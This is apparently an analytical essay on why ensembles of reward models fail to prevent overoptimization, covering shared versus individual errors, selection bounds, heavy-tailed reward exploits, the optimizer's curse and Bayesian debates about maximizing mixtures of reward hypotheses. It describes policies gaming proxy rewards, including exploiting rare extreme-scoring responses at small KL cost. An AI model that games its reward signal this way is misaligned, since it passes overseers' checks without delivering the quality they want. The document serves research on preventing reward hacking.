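In several experiments, policies found responses that every member of an ensemble overrated. Splitting each member's error into a shared part and an individual part shows why adding members doesn't help against such responses and why the cautious rules help only indirectly. It also shows that high error variance isn't enough to make quality fall.

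### The error that remains with any number of members

Suppose J reward models score responses on a common scale. Member j's score for a response is

rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ,

where q is the response's true quality, c is the shared error and uⱼ is member j's individual error. Across the responses to one prompt, c and the uⱼ average zero and are independent of each other. (An error that is the same for every response to a prompt can't change which response wins, so we can ignore it.)

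The ensemble mean is q + c + (1/J) Σⱼ uⱼ. The J individual errors have a total variance of J · Var(u), and dividing their sum by J divides that variance by J². The error of the mean therefore has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Let σ² = Var(c) + Var(u) be the error variance of a single member, and let ρ = Var(c)/σ², which is also the correlation between two members' errors. The same variance is then

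σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J.

With independent errors it would be σ²/J, so the ensemble is as accurate as

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members. This is the effective number of members, and it can't exceed 1/ρ however large J becomes. The formula comes from survey statistics, where interviewing five people in one household can reveal less than interviewing five strangers.

Suppose each member's error has variance σ² = 1, any two members' errors have correlation ρ = 0.5, and the ensemble has J = 5 members. The error variance of the mean is then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so averaging five members reduces the variance as much as averaging 1.67 independent ones would. With twenty members this effective number is 1.90, and it can't exceed 2 however many are added. Afrin and Shihab measured an effective number of about 1.5 for four models from three families, which implies a ρ of about 0.56, slightly above the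 0.5 assumed here.

### How much a search can gain from the error

In best-of-n with K samples, the response with the highest ensemble mean tends to be one that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on this overstatement for errors whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Let z₁, …, z_K be the ensemble's errors on the K responses. For any s > 0,

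E[max zₖ] ≤ (1/s) log Σₖ E[exp(s zₖ)] ≤ (log K)/s + sv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2 log K/v), so the expected overstatement is at most √(2v log K). For K = 64, this bound is 2.88 with one member (v = 1) and 2.23 with the five members above (v = 0.6). Adding more members cannot bring the bound below 2.04, because v never drops below 0.5.

The bound is loose. Across 120 simulated combinations of J, K and ρ, the actual overstatement never exceeded 56% of it. If quality and errors are both normally distributed and quality has variance 1, we can work out the expected values for K = 64 directly:

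| Ensemble, ρ = 0.5 | Error variance | Bound on overstatement | Expected overstatement | Expected quality of selected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1.0 | 2.88 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Five members | 0.6 | 2.23 | 1.11 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited members | 0.5 | 2.04 | 0.96 | 1.91 |

The best of the 64 responses has an expected quality of 2.34. Averaging five reward models cuts the overstatement by a third but raises quality by only 12%. This fits the audits in which overstatement fell more than selection improved.

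The bound also holds for a search that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, but only if the errors still average zero given everything the search has seen. Afrin and Shihab warn that policy training can break this condition, because it moves the policy towards responses whose scores are unreliable. The guarantee therefore suits best-of-n better than reinforcement learning.

### Why agreement can't rule out a shared error

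Subtract the ensemble mean from one member's score, and both q and c cancel. Only the individual errors remain, so the expected variance of the members' scores for a response is

((J − 1)/J) · Var(u).

In the example, the disagreement is 0.4. It would still be 0.4 if the shared error had ten times the variance, or none. Disagreement measures only individual error, which is the first of Afrin and Shihab's two main results. When they checked the formula on two real reward models, it predicted a disagreement of 0.147, and they measured 0.176.

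This may limit how useful disagreement is for choosing which training data to collect. In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained one 1.5-billion-parameter policy on preferences for the prompts where the judges disagreed most, and another on preferences for randomly chosen prompts. The first policy scored 0.023 higher with a held-out judge, but with three training seeds the 95% interval runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot is weak evidence either way.

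Their second result is that the members' scores can't reveal the shared error at all. Take any quantity h that varies between responses, and suppose the true quality is q + h and the shared error is c − h. Every score stays exactly the same:

(q + h) + (c − h) + uⱼ = q + c + uⱼ.

If five reward models all score a long summary two points above a short one, the long summary may be two points better, or the summaries may be equally good and all five models may overrate length. No statistic computed from the scores can distinguish these cases, however many models are in the ensemble. Models can easily agree on a wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

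Estimating the shared error requires an outside measure of quality or an assumption about the form the error takes. Independent noise of variance τ² in the outside measure inflates the estimated error variance by τ². Using two outside measures with independent noise removes this inflation, because the noise does not contribute to the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors. In a simulation where the true error variance was 0.625, the estimate from one measure rose from 0.62 to 1.63 as τ² went from 0 to 1, while the estimate from two measures stayed at 0.62. The method is most credible when the two measures work differently, such as an exact answer check and a held-out reward model, because two similar language models could share errors with each other and with the ensemble.

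### Why the cautious rules pass the shared error on

An error that all members share changes the combined score by the same amount under the mean, the median and both cautious rules. For any rule f with this property,

f(r₁, …, r_J) = q + c + f(u₁, …, u_J).

The choice of rule affects only the last term, and the shared error remains in full. Unequal weights don't reduce the shared error either, as long as they add up to one.

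When the members are equally uncertain about every response, the worst-case rule is noisier than the mean. The lowest of five independent normal errors has a variance of about 0.45 · Var(u), compared with 0.2 · Var(u) for their mean. In the running example, this gives a total error variance of 0.72 for the worst-case rule and 0.60 for the mean.

The cautious rules gain an advantage when the members disagree more on some responses than on others, because the rules then steer the policy away from the responses with more disagreement. This also protects against shared errors if those errors tend to be largest on the same responses, but there is no way to confirm that from the scores.

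Real errors can also fall between the two categories. Suppose three of five members overrate a response by d points. The mean rises by 0.6d, the median by d and the minimum not at all. If diversity means that only a minority of members avoid an error, it can therefore help the worst-case rule much more than it helps the mean.

### A proof that averaging works, and what it assumes

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that seems to contradict all this. As the number of reward models J in an ensemble grows, the gold reward earned by a policy optimized against their mean approaches that of a policy optimized against the gold reward itself, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√J. The theorem concerns the exact optimum of the reinforcement learning objective with KL weight λ. It assumes that all rewards are bounded,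 that the reward models are independent draws from one distribution (different training runs, for example), and that this distribution's average score for every response equals the gold reward r\*.

The proof has two steps. The first bounds the difference in gold reward by

(W/λ) · SD(r\*) · (root mean square error of the ensemble mean),

where SD(r\*) is the standard deviation of the gold reward, both it and the error refer to the starting policy's responses, and W limits how much the optimization can multiply any response's probability. The second step shows that the error shrinks. If Δᵢ = rᵢ − r\* is the error of member i, the mean square error of the ensemble mean is

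(1/J²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[ΔᵢΔⱼ].

Because the members are independent and unbiased, every term with i ≠ j is zero. Each of the J remaining terms equals one member's mean square error, so the total is that error divided by J.

With a shared error, Δᵢ = c + uᵢ, and each of the J(J − 1) cross terms equals Var(c) instead of zero. The variance of the average error is again Var(c) + Var(u)/J, which approaches Var(c) rather than zero as J grows. The first step still works if we replace the target r\* with r\* + c, so as members are added, the policy converges to the one that is optimal for the true reward plus the shared error.

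Which assumption fails depends on what we treat as random. If the comparisons are fixed and only the seeds vary, the members are independent draws, but their average is r\* + c. If the comparisons are also random, the average over all possible datasets might be r\*, but members trained on the same dataset are no longer independent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that they assume unbiased reward models and leave systematic biases to future work. Their experiments test other results in the paper and don't include an ensemble.

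The guarantee is also weak when the KL penalty is weak. For rewards between −1 and 1, W in the proof can be as large as e^(2/λ), so W/λ can reach about 7.4 at λ = 1 and about 4.9 billion at λ = 0.1. If the gold reward's standard deviation and a single member's error are both 0.5, the guarantee at λ = 0.1 gives no useful bound until the ensemble has around 4 × 10¹⁷ members. Real ensembles may do far better than this worst case. The constant is so large because the proof measures errors on the starting policy's typical responses, while a weak penalty lets the optimized policy concentrate on rare ones.

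### What heavy-tailed errors change

The selection bound assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they aren't, treating the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise.

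If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, another policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it by producing responses with enormous scores slightly more often. Suppose a response from the starting policy scores above t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of scores above 10,000 from 10⁻¹² to 0.001 adds at least 10 points to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million to just 0.00001 also adds at least 10 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the score had a normal distribution with variance 1, a policy could gain at most 0.2 points at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats.

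If true quality has a light-tailed distribution, a policy very close to the starting one must have nearly the same average quality. So if errors also make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can grow without limit while true quality doesn't improve. This holds even if the errors aren't independent of quality.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. With a fixed KL weight, Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to both keep growing, in which case quality might rise too. They worry more about training that holds KL near a target value. There, a policy can get more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and training puts little pressure on it to use the allowed KL to improve quality.

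Heavy tails would also make averaging less effective against individual errors. A very large sum of heavy-tailed errors usually comes from one extreme value rather than several large ones. With the 1/t³ tail, the mean of five independent errors exceeds a high threshold t about 1/25 as often as a single error does, but its tail still shrinks as 1/t³ and the theorem still applies. The minimum is much safer because it exceeds t only if all five errors do, which has probability 1/t¹⁵. A heavy-tailed shared error would remain under every rule.

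The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to be light-tailed. Both are small by late-2026 standards, with 1.4 billion parameters in one and 7 billion in the other, Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, but its scores for random text were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for text with extreme scores. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would gain about 0.03 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. They didn't search all possible text, and light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

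### When quality falls without heavy tails

If heavy tails aren't the cause, the decline in gold reward must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues prove that when quality and error are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. For example, independent normal noise slows the gain in quality but doesn't reverse it. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the decline Gao and colleagues observed probably comes from a dependence between error and quality.

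The dependence can be subtle. In one of their examples, quality V has a standard normal distribution. Responses with V between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and all other responses get no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails, but it is larger on mediocre responses than on excellent ones. If we accept only responses with proxy scores above a high threshold, most of them are mediocre responses with large positive errors.

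The next table extends the example to ensembles. It gives the average true quality of the responses whose ensemble mean is above a threshold.

| Ensemble | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member, or any number with fully shared errors | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Five members, half the error variance shared | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Five members, no shared error | 1.05 | 1.56 | 2.06 | 2.63 |

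With one reward model, stricter selection makes the accepted responses worse, which is overoptimization. Averaging five models with independent errors eliminates the decline over this range. If half of the error variance is shared, the decline returns and most of the benefit is lost. (Fewer responses pass a given threshold when the errors are smaller, but accepting equal fractions gives a similar pattern.) At extreme thresholds, the average quality of the responses accepted by the single model rises again towards 1, because the better mediocre responses need smaller errors in their favour to pass. The paper gives this limit as 0, which seems to be a mistake, but it is still right that quality doesn't grow without bound.

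High error variance makes the scores too optimistic, but it doesn't by itself lower quality. Quality falls when the responses with the largest errors are also poor ones, and averaging can prevent this only to the extent that the reward models don't share those errors.

### Where shared errors come from

The shared errors described below come from the labels, from training, and from how trained models score new text. Reducing the errors from each source requires a different kind of diversity among the models.

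| Source of shared error | Diversity that can reduce it | Diversity that leaves it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator bias | Different annotators, or a different kind of feedback | Seeds, pretraining, more labels from the same people |
| The same comparisons | Separately collected comparisons | Seeds, pretraining |
| The same pretraining | New pretraining seeds, and more so different corpora or model families | Fine-tuning seeds, extra heads |
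| Similar extrapolation | Evaluators that judge in a different way | Seeds, and often different model families |

Annotator bias is the hardest shared error for an ensemble to correct, because a reward model that overrates length may be accurately predicting the annotators' choices. Prompted language models avoid that bias but have others, such as favoring models that resemble them.

Errors from a common dataset can come from accidents of sampling, wrong labels and questions that the comparisons leave open. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an example of the last. Suppose annotators compare step-by-step answers only with each other, and short direct answers only with each other. Adding any constant to the scores of all the step-by-step answers leaves every Bradley-Terry probability in the dataset unchanged. The comparisons therefore contain no information about which kind of answer is better,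 so something else in training determines which kind scores higher. In a fine-tune ensemble, that may well be the pretrained network, in which case all the members share the same arbitrary preference. Pretraining each member separately could make this error differ between members, while comparing the two kinds of answer directly would remove it.

Dividing one dataset among the members reduces their overlap but leaves each with fewer comparisons, so Coste and colleagues decided against it. Collecting separate comparisons for each member avoids this trade-off but requires more labelling.

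Changing the pretraining seed changes the network but not the kind of text it learns from, so averaging across seeds can reduce only part of the error that comes from pretraining. The pretrain ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues still rewarded the same undesirable behaviors, and models from different families also make many of the same mistakes.

Reward models can extrapolate in similar ways, such as by rewarding length far beyond the lengths in the comparisons, even when their labels, data and pretraining all differ. A program that runs code or compares a final answer with the correct one doesn't extrapolate like this. It can still be wrong, for example when its tests miss a bug, but there is no reason to expect it to overrate the same responses as a panel of reward models. No such program exists for most of the tasks in these experiments, such as summaries and open-ended dialogue. The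 nearest substitute is to have people label what the optimized policy writes.

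## What the results imply for the idealized Bayesian argument

An agent that is unsure what people want can weight each hypothesis by its probability and maximize the average reward, rather than rely on a single reward model. A short proof shows that, on average, such an agent's choices turn out no worse than it expected. Yet policies trained on the average of several reward models still produce responses that every one of those models overrates. The proof is sound, so the experiments are evidence only about whether an ensemble meets its assumptions.

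### The no-disappointment theorem

Let q(y) be the true value of a response y, which the agent doesn't know, and let D be everything it has observed. The posterior mean of y is r̄(y) = E[q(y) | D]. The agent chooses y\*, the response with the highest posterior mean. Given D, y\* is one particular response, so

E[q(y\*) | D] = r̄(y\*), and averaging over D gives E[q(y\*)] = E[r̄(y\*)].

On average, the chosen response is worth exactly what the agent predicted. The proof holds for any number of candidates and any search method, so this is true whether the agent picks the best of two responses or the best of a million.

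The posterior mean is also the best objective to maximize. If another rule uses the same data to pick a response y′, its average reward is r̄(y′), which can't exceed r̄(y\*). *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) gives a general version of this argument, in which a rule that minimizes expected loss for each possible observation also minimizes the loss averaged over all observations.

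Such an agent therefore doesn't overoptimize on average. Adding candidates can only raise the highest posterior mean, and the expected true value rises with it. If the posterior mean is correct, the gold reward can rise and then fall only by bad luck.

The theorem rules out disappointment only on average over everything the true reward might be, so a particular choice can still turn out very badly. Suppose a response has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth −50. Its posterior mean is 0.49, so the agent prefers it to a response that is certainly worth 0.4, despite the 1% chance of −50.

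The argument also requires the prior and likelihood to be correct, meaning that, given the data, the true reward is distributed as the posterior describes. Every coherent Bayesian agent expects no disappointment according to its own probabilities, however poor they are. *The E-Posterior* (2023) states the usual condition that the prior must truly represent the agent's beliefs. That condition is enough for the agent to expect no disappointment, but a developer who knows something the agent doesn't can still expect it to be disappointed.

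### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies what happens when a decision maker takes unbiased estimates at face value. In its simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

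The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If they are one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. At two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. Smith and Winkler gave these disappointment figures in a 2007 correction. The original paper had 0.22 and 0.05, apparently because the simulation subtracted the value of the best option instead of the chosen one.

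Gelman (2026) points out in a blog post, also titled *The optimizer's curse*, that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. When all three options are worth zero, no other choice would have been better.

The curse is consistent with the rule for averaging conditional expectations, which the proof above relies on, although one reader of that post thought the two conflicted. They start from different kinds of unbiasedness. The estimates in the curse are unbiased given the true values, so the estimates for an option worth μ average μ. A posterior mean is unbiased given the estimates, meaning that among options with a posterior mean of m, the true values average m. The agent knows the estimates but not the true values when it chooses, so only the second property still holds for the option it selects.

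Smith and Winkler therefore recommend combining the estimates with a prior and choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. If true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors are normal with variance v, the posterior mean is the estimate divided by 1 + v. In the earlier example, five reward models shared half of their error variance, and v was 0.6. The highest-scoring of 64 responses had an average score of 2.96 and an average quality of 1.85. Dividing the scores by 1.6 corrects the average prediction to 1.85, but the same response still ranks first.

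The choice itself can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, imagines ten boxes of gold coins. One has an accurate label of 50. The other nine have labels distorted by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of these labels is 60. Each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins. Someone who knows how noisy the labels are, and expects the boxes to be fairly similar, chooses the box labeled 50 over the one labeled 60.

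The scores of an ordinary reward ensemble are closer to noisy estimates, like the labels on the boxes, than to posterior means. Averaging reduces the noise but doesn't discount the scores for the noise that remains.

### Demski's objection to mixtures

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) starts from the intuition that if a slightly wrong reward function is unsafe to optimize hard, a weighted average of several should be unsafe too, since the average is just another slightly wrong reward function. The average may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimization pressure, but that is a difference of degree. The ensemble experiments fit this description fairly well, because ensembles often delayed or reduced the declines but did not reliably prevent them.

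Demski grants that maximizing expected reward would be the best strategy if the true reward were really drawn from the agent's distribution. But an agent is a small part of the world it has to model, so its distribution will leave things out. The usual weaker assumption is realizability, which means that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Without it, an agent can repeatedly make predictions that are too high, update on every case, and still predict too high, because none of its hypotheses accounts for the pattern.

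Demski would prefer an agent with a calibration guarantee, because such an agent learns to correct such a pattern directly. If options rated above 0.99 usually turn out to be worth 0.5, the agent marks them down, and options rated 0.989 move to the top. But the agent needs experience with similar options to learn this, so the guarantee offers little protection against extreme responses that it has rarely or never seen, which strong optimization tends to find.

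Realizability may not be enough either. Suppose the true reward function has a probability of 0.4, a false one has 0.6, and both range from 0 to 1. One response scores 1 on the true function and 0 on the false one, and another does the reverse. Their weighted averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the agent picks the response that scores 0 on the true function. Demski concludes that only a probability above one half guarantees the true function any influence in the worst case. If 0.4 was the right probability, the agent made a reasonable choice and was unlucky. The real worry is that a flawed learning process will give the true function too little weight.

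In the comments, Armstrong agreed that realizability is necessary but hoped to guarantee it by defining the correct reward as the output of a specified process for working out human preferences. If the set of hypotheses includes every possible output of that process, it must include the correct reward. The agent would then only have to recognize problems when they arise, not foresee them all. Armstrong also objected that the one-half threshold applies only when value is roughly linear in resources. If the true function drops steeply whenever something essential runs out, the average drops too, so the agent has a strong reason to avoid that outcome even at a probability below one-half.

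Demski accepted that further assumptions could help, such as the assumption that hypotheses that fit the same data should agree about a lot. This would make it hard to score well under most of them but very badly under one. Demski doubted that this would be enough.

Another commenter argued that an uncertain agent would ask before acting. If a plan has very low reward under even one plausible hypothesis, finding out whether that hypothesis is right is very valuable. On this view, the set of hypotheses doesn't have to include the true reward, as long as any plan that is very bad under the true reward is also very bad under some hypothesis in the set. Demski replied that the agent eventually runs out of useful questions. It is left with hypotheses that no available evidence can separate, and it then optimizes their average as hard as before. In unfamiliar situations, where the hypotheses differ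 most, a plan's average reward can be high enough for the agent to choose it even if its reward is very low under one hypothesis.

Most of the ensemble experiments can't settle this exchange, because the researchers kept the reward models fixed while the policy trained. The iterated RLHF experiments come closest to settling it, and in them new labels between rounds reduced overoptimization but did not end it. However, the researchers collected those labels on a schedule rather than where the models were most uncertain.

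### Armstrong's conditions

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) defends behavior that looks like a failure. A robot in a corridor earns reward for every turn it spends at one end, but it doesn't know whether that is the left end or the right. It considers the left slightly more probable, so it goes left and stays there forever, even though the right end is almost as likely to be the rewarded one. Someone who cared only about the right end would still accept the policy "go to the more probable end" if they had to approve it before knowing which end that would be, because moving back and forth wastes turns in the middle.

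Armstrong concludes that we need not unduly fear maximizing a mixture under four conditions:

- The agent averages over the reward functions instead of using only the most probable one.
- The ideal reward function is among them, and nothing in the learning process unfairly lowers its probability.
- The functions are on comparable scales.
- If the ideal function has diminishing returns, the learning process takes this into account.

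An ensemble mean roughly meets the condition about averaging, and researchers can at least check the scales. Shared errors cast doubt on the condition that the ideal function is present, which Armstrong also thinks is the hardest to ensure. Proxies tend to be simpler than what people really want, so any preference for simple hypotheses disfavors the right one.

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong considers cautious rules such as taking the minimum over several reward functions. Anyone who adopts the minimum should have a reason to expect it to work, and that reason is information the agent could build into the mixture. The agent can then weigh the danger against other gains, which it can't do with the minimum. In one of Armstrong's examples, something essential is already below its critical level, and an agent following the minimum rule gives up almost any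 amount of ordinary value for a tiny chance of repairing it.

A commenter on the same post describes a case where worst-case reasoning seems right: a driver has to cross a minefield where an opponent has placed the mines to do the most harm. Policy training partly resembles this, since it favors responses that the reward model overrates. But the search doesn't change what people want, and the no-disappointment theorem covers any search through the responses. People who deliberately gave misleading feedback would be closer to the opponent in the minefield, and a correct likelihood would have to allow for them.

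Armstrong also accepts that the problem remains whenever the hypotheses leave out a variable that matters. So Armstrong and Demski agree about the theorem and disagree mainly about how closely a real agent can meet its conditions.

### Good beliefs and estimated beliefs

The *AISC team report* (2023), from a project at AI Safety Camp, works through both cases. With ideal beliefs, the Bayesian objective stays accurate even when the agent maximizes it. In one example, true values are uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5, and each option's proxy score has a normal error whose standard deviation is random, with an average of 0.3. An extremely high score then mainly indicates a large error. As the score increases, the expected true value rises at first and then falls back toward zero. The Bayesian correction therefore changes the ranking of the options as well as their predicted values,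 and an agent with correct beliefs picks an option with a moderate score.

A real agent has only an estimate of the ideal beliefs, so it maximizes a proxy for the ideal objective. The AISC team calls this a second-level Goodhart's law. Adding a probability distribution over possible beliefs would only move the problem up a level. The team suspects that extra levels don't help, since an agent could improve its estimate this way only if it had used its knowledge badly the first time. They still expect Bayesian reasoning to shrink the problem, because the estimated beliefs should be closer to the ideal beliefs than the raw proxy is to the truth.

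Their best guess is that the prior has to contain whatever the designers know about where the proxy fails, and they admit they are confused about what a correct prior would be. The lecture notes *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) raise the same difficulty about Smith and Winkler's proposed remedy, which depends on probability distributions that someone has to supply.

### Features that no proxy mentions

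Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* analyzes proxies that ignore some of the features that matter. Resources are limited, and raising any feature uses some of them up. If a proxy rewards only certain features, maximizing it pushes all the others to their lowest possible level, because as long as an ignored feature is above its minimum, one can lower it and use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy rewards.

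In Neth's example, the true value is happiness x plus beauty y, neither can go below zero, and the budget constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Optimizing a proxy that measures only happiness moves the world from (3, 3), worth 6, to about (4.25, 0), worth 4.25. Neth's general condition for ending up worse off than at the start is that some ignored feature starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. The state (2, 2), worth 4, doesn't meet this condition, and optimizing the same proxy from there brings a small improvement.

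Neth cites the ensembles of Coste and colleagues as an example of using several proxies, but notes that even a set of proxies can miss features that nobody can measure. If no model in an ensemble rewards beauty, for example, the average of the models doesn't either.

This doesn't refute the Bayesian argument, because Neth's model mostly sets uncertainty aside. Suppose the agent gives some probability p to the hypothesis that beauty matters as much as happiness, and otherwise believes that only happiness matters. It then maximizes x + py:

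| Probability that beauty matters | Happiness | Beauty | True value if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.2 | 4.06 | 1.74 | 5.80 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

A probability of 0.2 recovers about two thirds of the loss, although below about 0.05 the agent devotes nothing to beauty. A modest probability helps because each additional unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last, so the agent can gain a lot of beauty by giving up a little happiness. This supports Armstrong's view that the shape of the trade-off matters. In the earlier example with two responses, no compromise was available, and a probability of 0.4 recovered none of the loss.

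### A calibration test for the ensemble mean

If the ensemble mean were a correct posterior mean, the scores of the responses it selects would match their true rewards on average. One can test this by selecting responses with the mean, having a trusted judge evaluate them, and computing the average gap between the ensemble's scores and the judge's. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so the test should compare improvements over a reference response instead of raw scores. Random noise in the judge makes the average gap harder to measure but doesn't shift it, whereas errors that the judge shares with the ensemble can hide part of the gap.

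If the gap between the mean score and the judged reward persists over many tasks, that is evidence against the mean being a correct posterior mean, but not against the theorem, which applies only to agents with the correct posterior. The gap is harmless when scores are too high only in the way the optimizer's curse predicts for equally reliable estimates, because shrinking them all by the same factor corrects the forecast without changing the choices. A fall in the judged reward as n increases in best-of-n sampling is more serious, because no correction that preserves the order of the scores can fix it.

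The number of tasks matters more than the number of prompts. A gold model is one draw from the possible true rewards, and the same draw applies to every prompt. Suppose an agent correctly believes there is a 90% chance that lists are worth 1 and a 10% chance that they are worth −3, which gives a posterior mean of 0.6. If lists are worth −3 under the gold model, the agent will overrate them by 3.6 on each of 1,000 prompts. A researcher would see a large and consistent gap, though the agent's beliefs were correct. Gaps in the same direction across many independent gold models or groups of annotators would be much harder to explain as bad luck. The size of the gaps matters too, since a correct posterior mean can be slightly too high most of the time if it is occasionally far too low.

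The ensemble mean overstated the quality of the selected responses in the audits by Afrin and Shihab, and quality fell during optimization against it in several of the reinforcement learning experiments. None of these studies reports selected responses that were consistently better than the mean implied. But the studies are not fully independent, since several used the same Reddit data or gold model. Coste and colleagues also flipped labels partly to make overoptimization visible. The evidence is good enough to reject the ensemble means in these experiments as correct posterior means, but too narrow to estimate how far an ensemble mean would be from actual quality on a new task or with a stronger model.

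### Why a gain from caution is also evidence

The variance-penalized rule gives another way to test whether the ensemble mean is a correct posterior mean, and it doesn't require calibrated scores. Optimizing a correct posterior mean already gives the highest expected reward, so subtracting a penalty can at best make no difference. If a penalty reliably raises the gold reward, the mean was wrong.

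Penalties did raise it for Coste and colleagues and for Zhai and colleagues. They also raised it with Yang and colleagues' Laplace approximation, so that explicit posterior was wrong as well.

Such a gain shows that the ensemble mean is a biased estimate of the posterior mean. Suppose that responses with an ensemble mean of m and a variance of s² are worth m − 0.5s² on average. Then m − 0.5s² is a better estimate of the posterior mean, and an agent that maximizes it is correcting a known bias and doesn't need to be risk-averse. This applies Armstrong's argument about conservative rules to reward models.

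Some of the gain could come from tuning the penalty on the gold reward, which uses information that isn't used in computing the mean. The lack of a gain also doesn't show that the mean was right. Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, found no consistent gain from a penalty, but the mean may still have been wrong because the reward models shared errors.

### A missing hypothesis

Suppose five reward models each give a list-heavy answer a score of 2 and a plain answer a score of 1. The mean, the median, the worst-case rule and the variance-penalized rule all rank the list-heavy answer higher, because the models give identical scores.

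Now suppose a correct posterior would also include a hypothesis that none of the five represents. It has a probability of 0.2, and it values the list at −4 and the plain answer at 1. The posterior means are then

list: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.8

plain answer: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.0

and the plain answer wins. The ensemble overstates the list by 1.2 points on average. The five scores alone can't reveal this.

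Even if the ensemble includes the missing hypothesis, the list remains the better choice as long as that hypothesis has a probability below one sixth. If a developer added a sixth reward model that represented this hypothesis and gave all six equal weight, the two answers would tie at 1.0.

An experiment could easily miss the fault. In 80% of cases the list really is worth 2, so a test with one gold model would usually show no gap. Even with ten independent gold models, there is about an 11% chance that none would show a gap.

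The example also shows that the argument about asking questions holds only if at least one of the agent's hypotheses includes the danger. With the correct posterior, an agent that could learn the truth before choosing would earn 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 on average instead of 1.0, so the answer is worth up to 0.8 points. The five-member ensemble gives an agent no reason to ask, because all its members already agree.

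### Better inference or missing hypotheses

An optimist could say that the gaps come from crude inference and will close as inference improves. Five training runs are a poor substitute for a posterior, and several changes that should bring an ensemble closer to a posterior helped, such as pretraining the members separately or training on all the comparisons from every round. Once researchers find a bias, they can also add a hypothesis that corrects it. For example, after seeing summaries double in length, a developer could add reward models that give no credit for length and use new comparisons to decide between these and the original models.

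The pessimistic reading is that any set of hypotheses we can build will omit something that matters, and that optimization will exploit the omission. Evaluators from different model families still share many mistakes, and the image experiments by Izmailov and colleagues suggest that better inference can make results worse when the prior is poor.

The experiments support the pessimistic reading for ensembles whose members come from similar training. When the members' errors overlap, adding more members soon stops helping, while new labels and correct answers supply information the members lacked. The optimistic reading has not been fairly tested, since nobody has optimized a language model against a close approximation to a posterior over rewards, with a prior designed to include known biases. The reward models tested so far are also small by late-2026 standards. Larger ones may represent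 more of what people care about, but stronger policies will search for the remaining errors more effectively.

The two readings also differ about how hard it is safe to optimize. If inference can become nearly perfect, the limit on safe optimization should eventually disappear. Demski suspects instead that better knowledge of the reward justifies more optimization, but never an unlimited amount. Quantilization, which picks at random from the best few percent of a trusted set of actions instead of taking the very best, has this property, and Demski finds that appealing.

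To separate the two explanations, researchers could first keep the set of reward hypotheses fixed and approximate the posterior more and more closely, then keep the inference method fixed and add hypotheses about length, lists and other known biases. If only the added hypotheses narrowed the gap on new gold models, better inference alone would not solve the problem.
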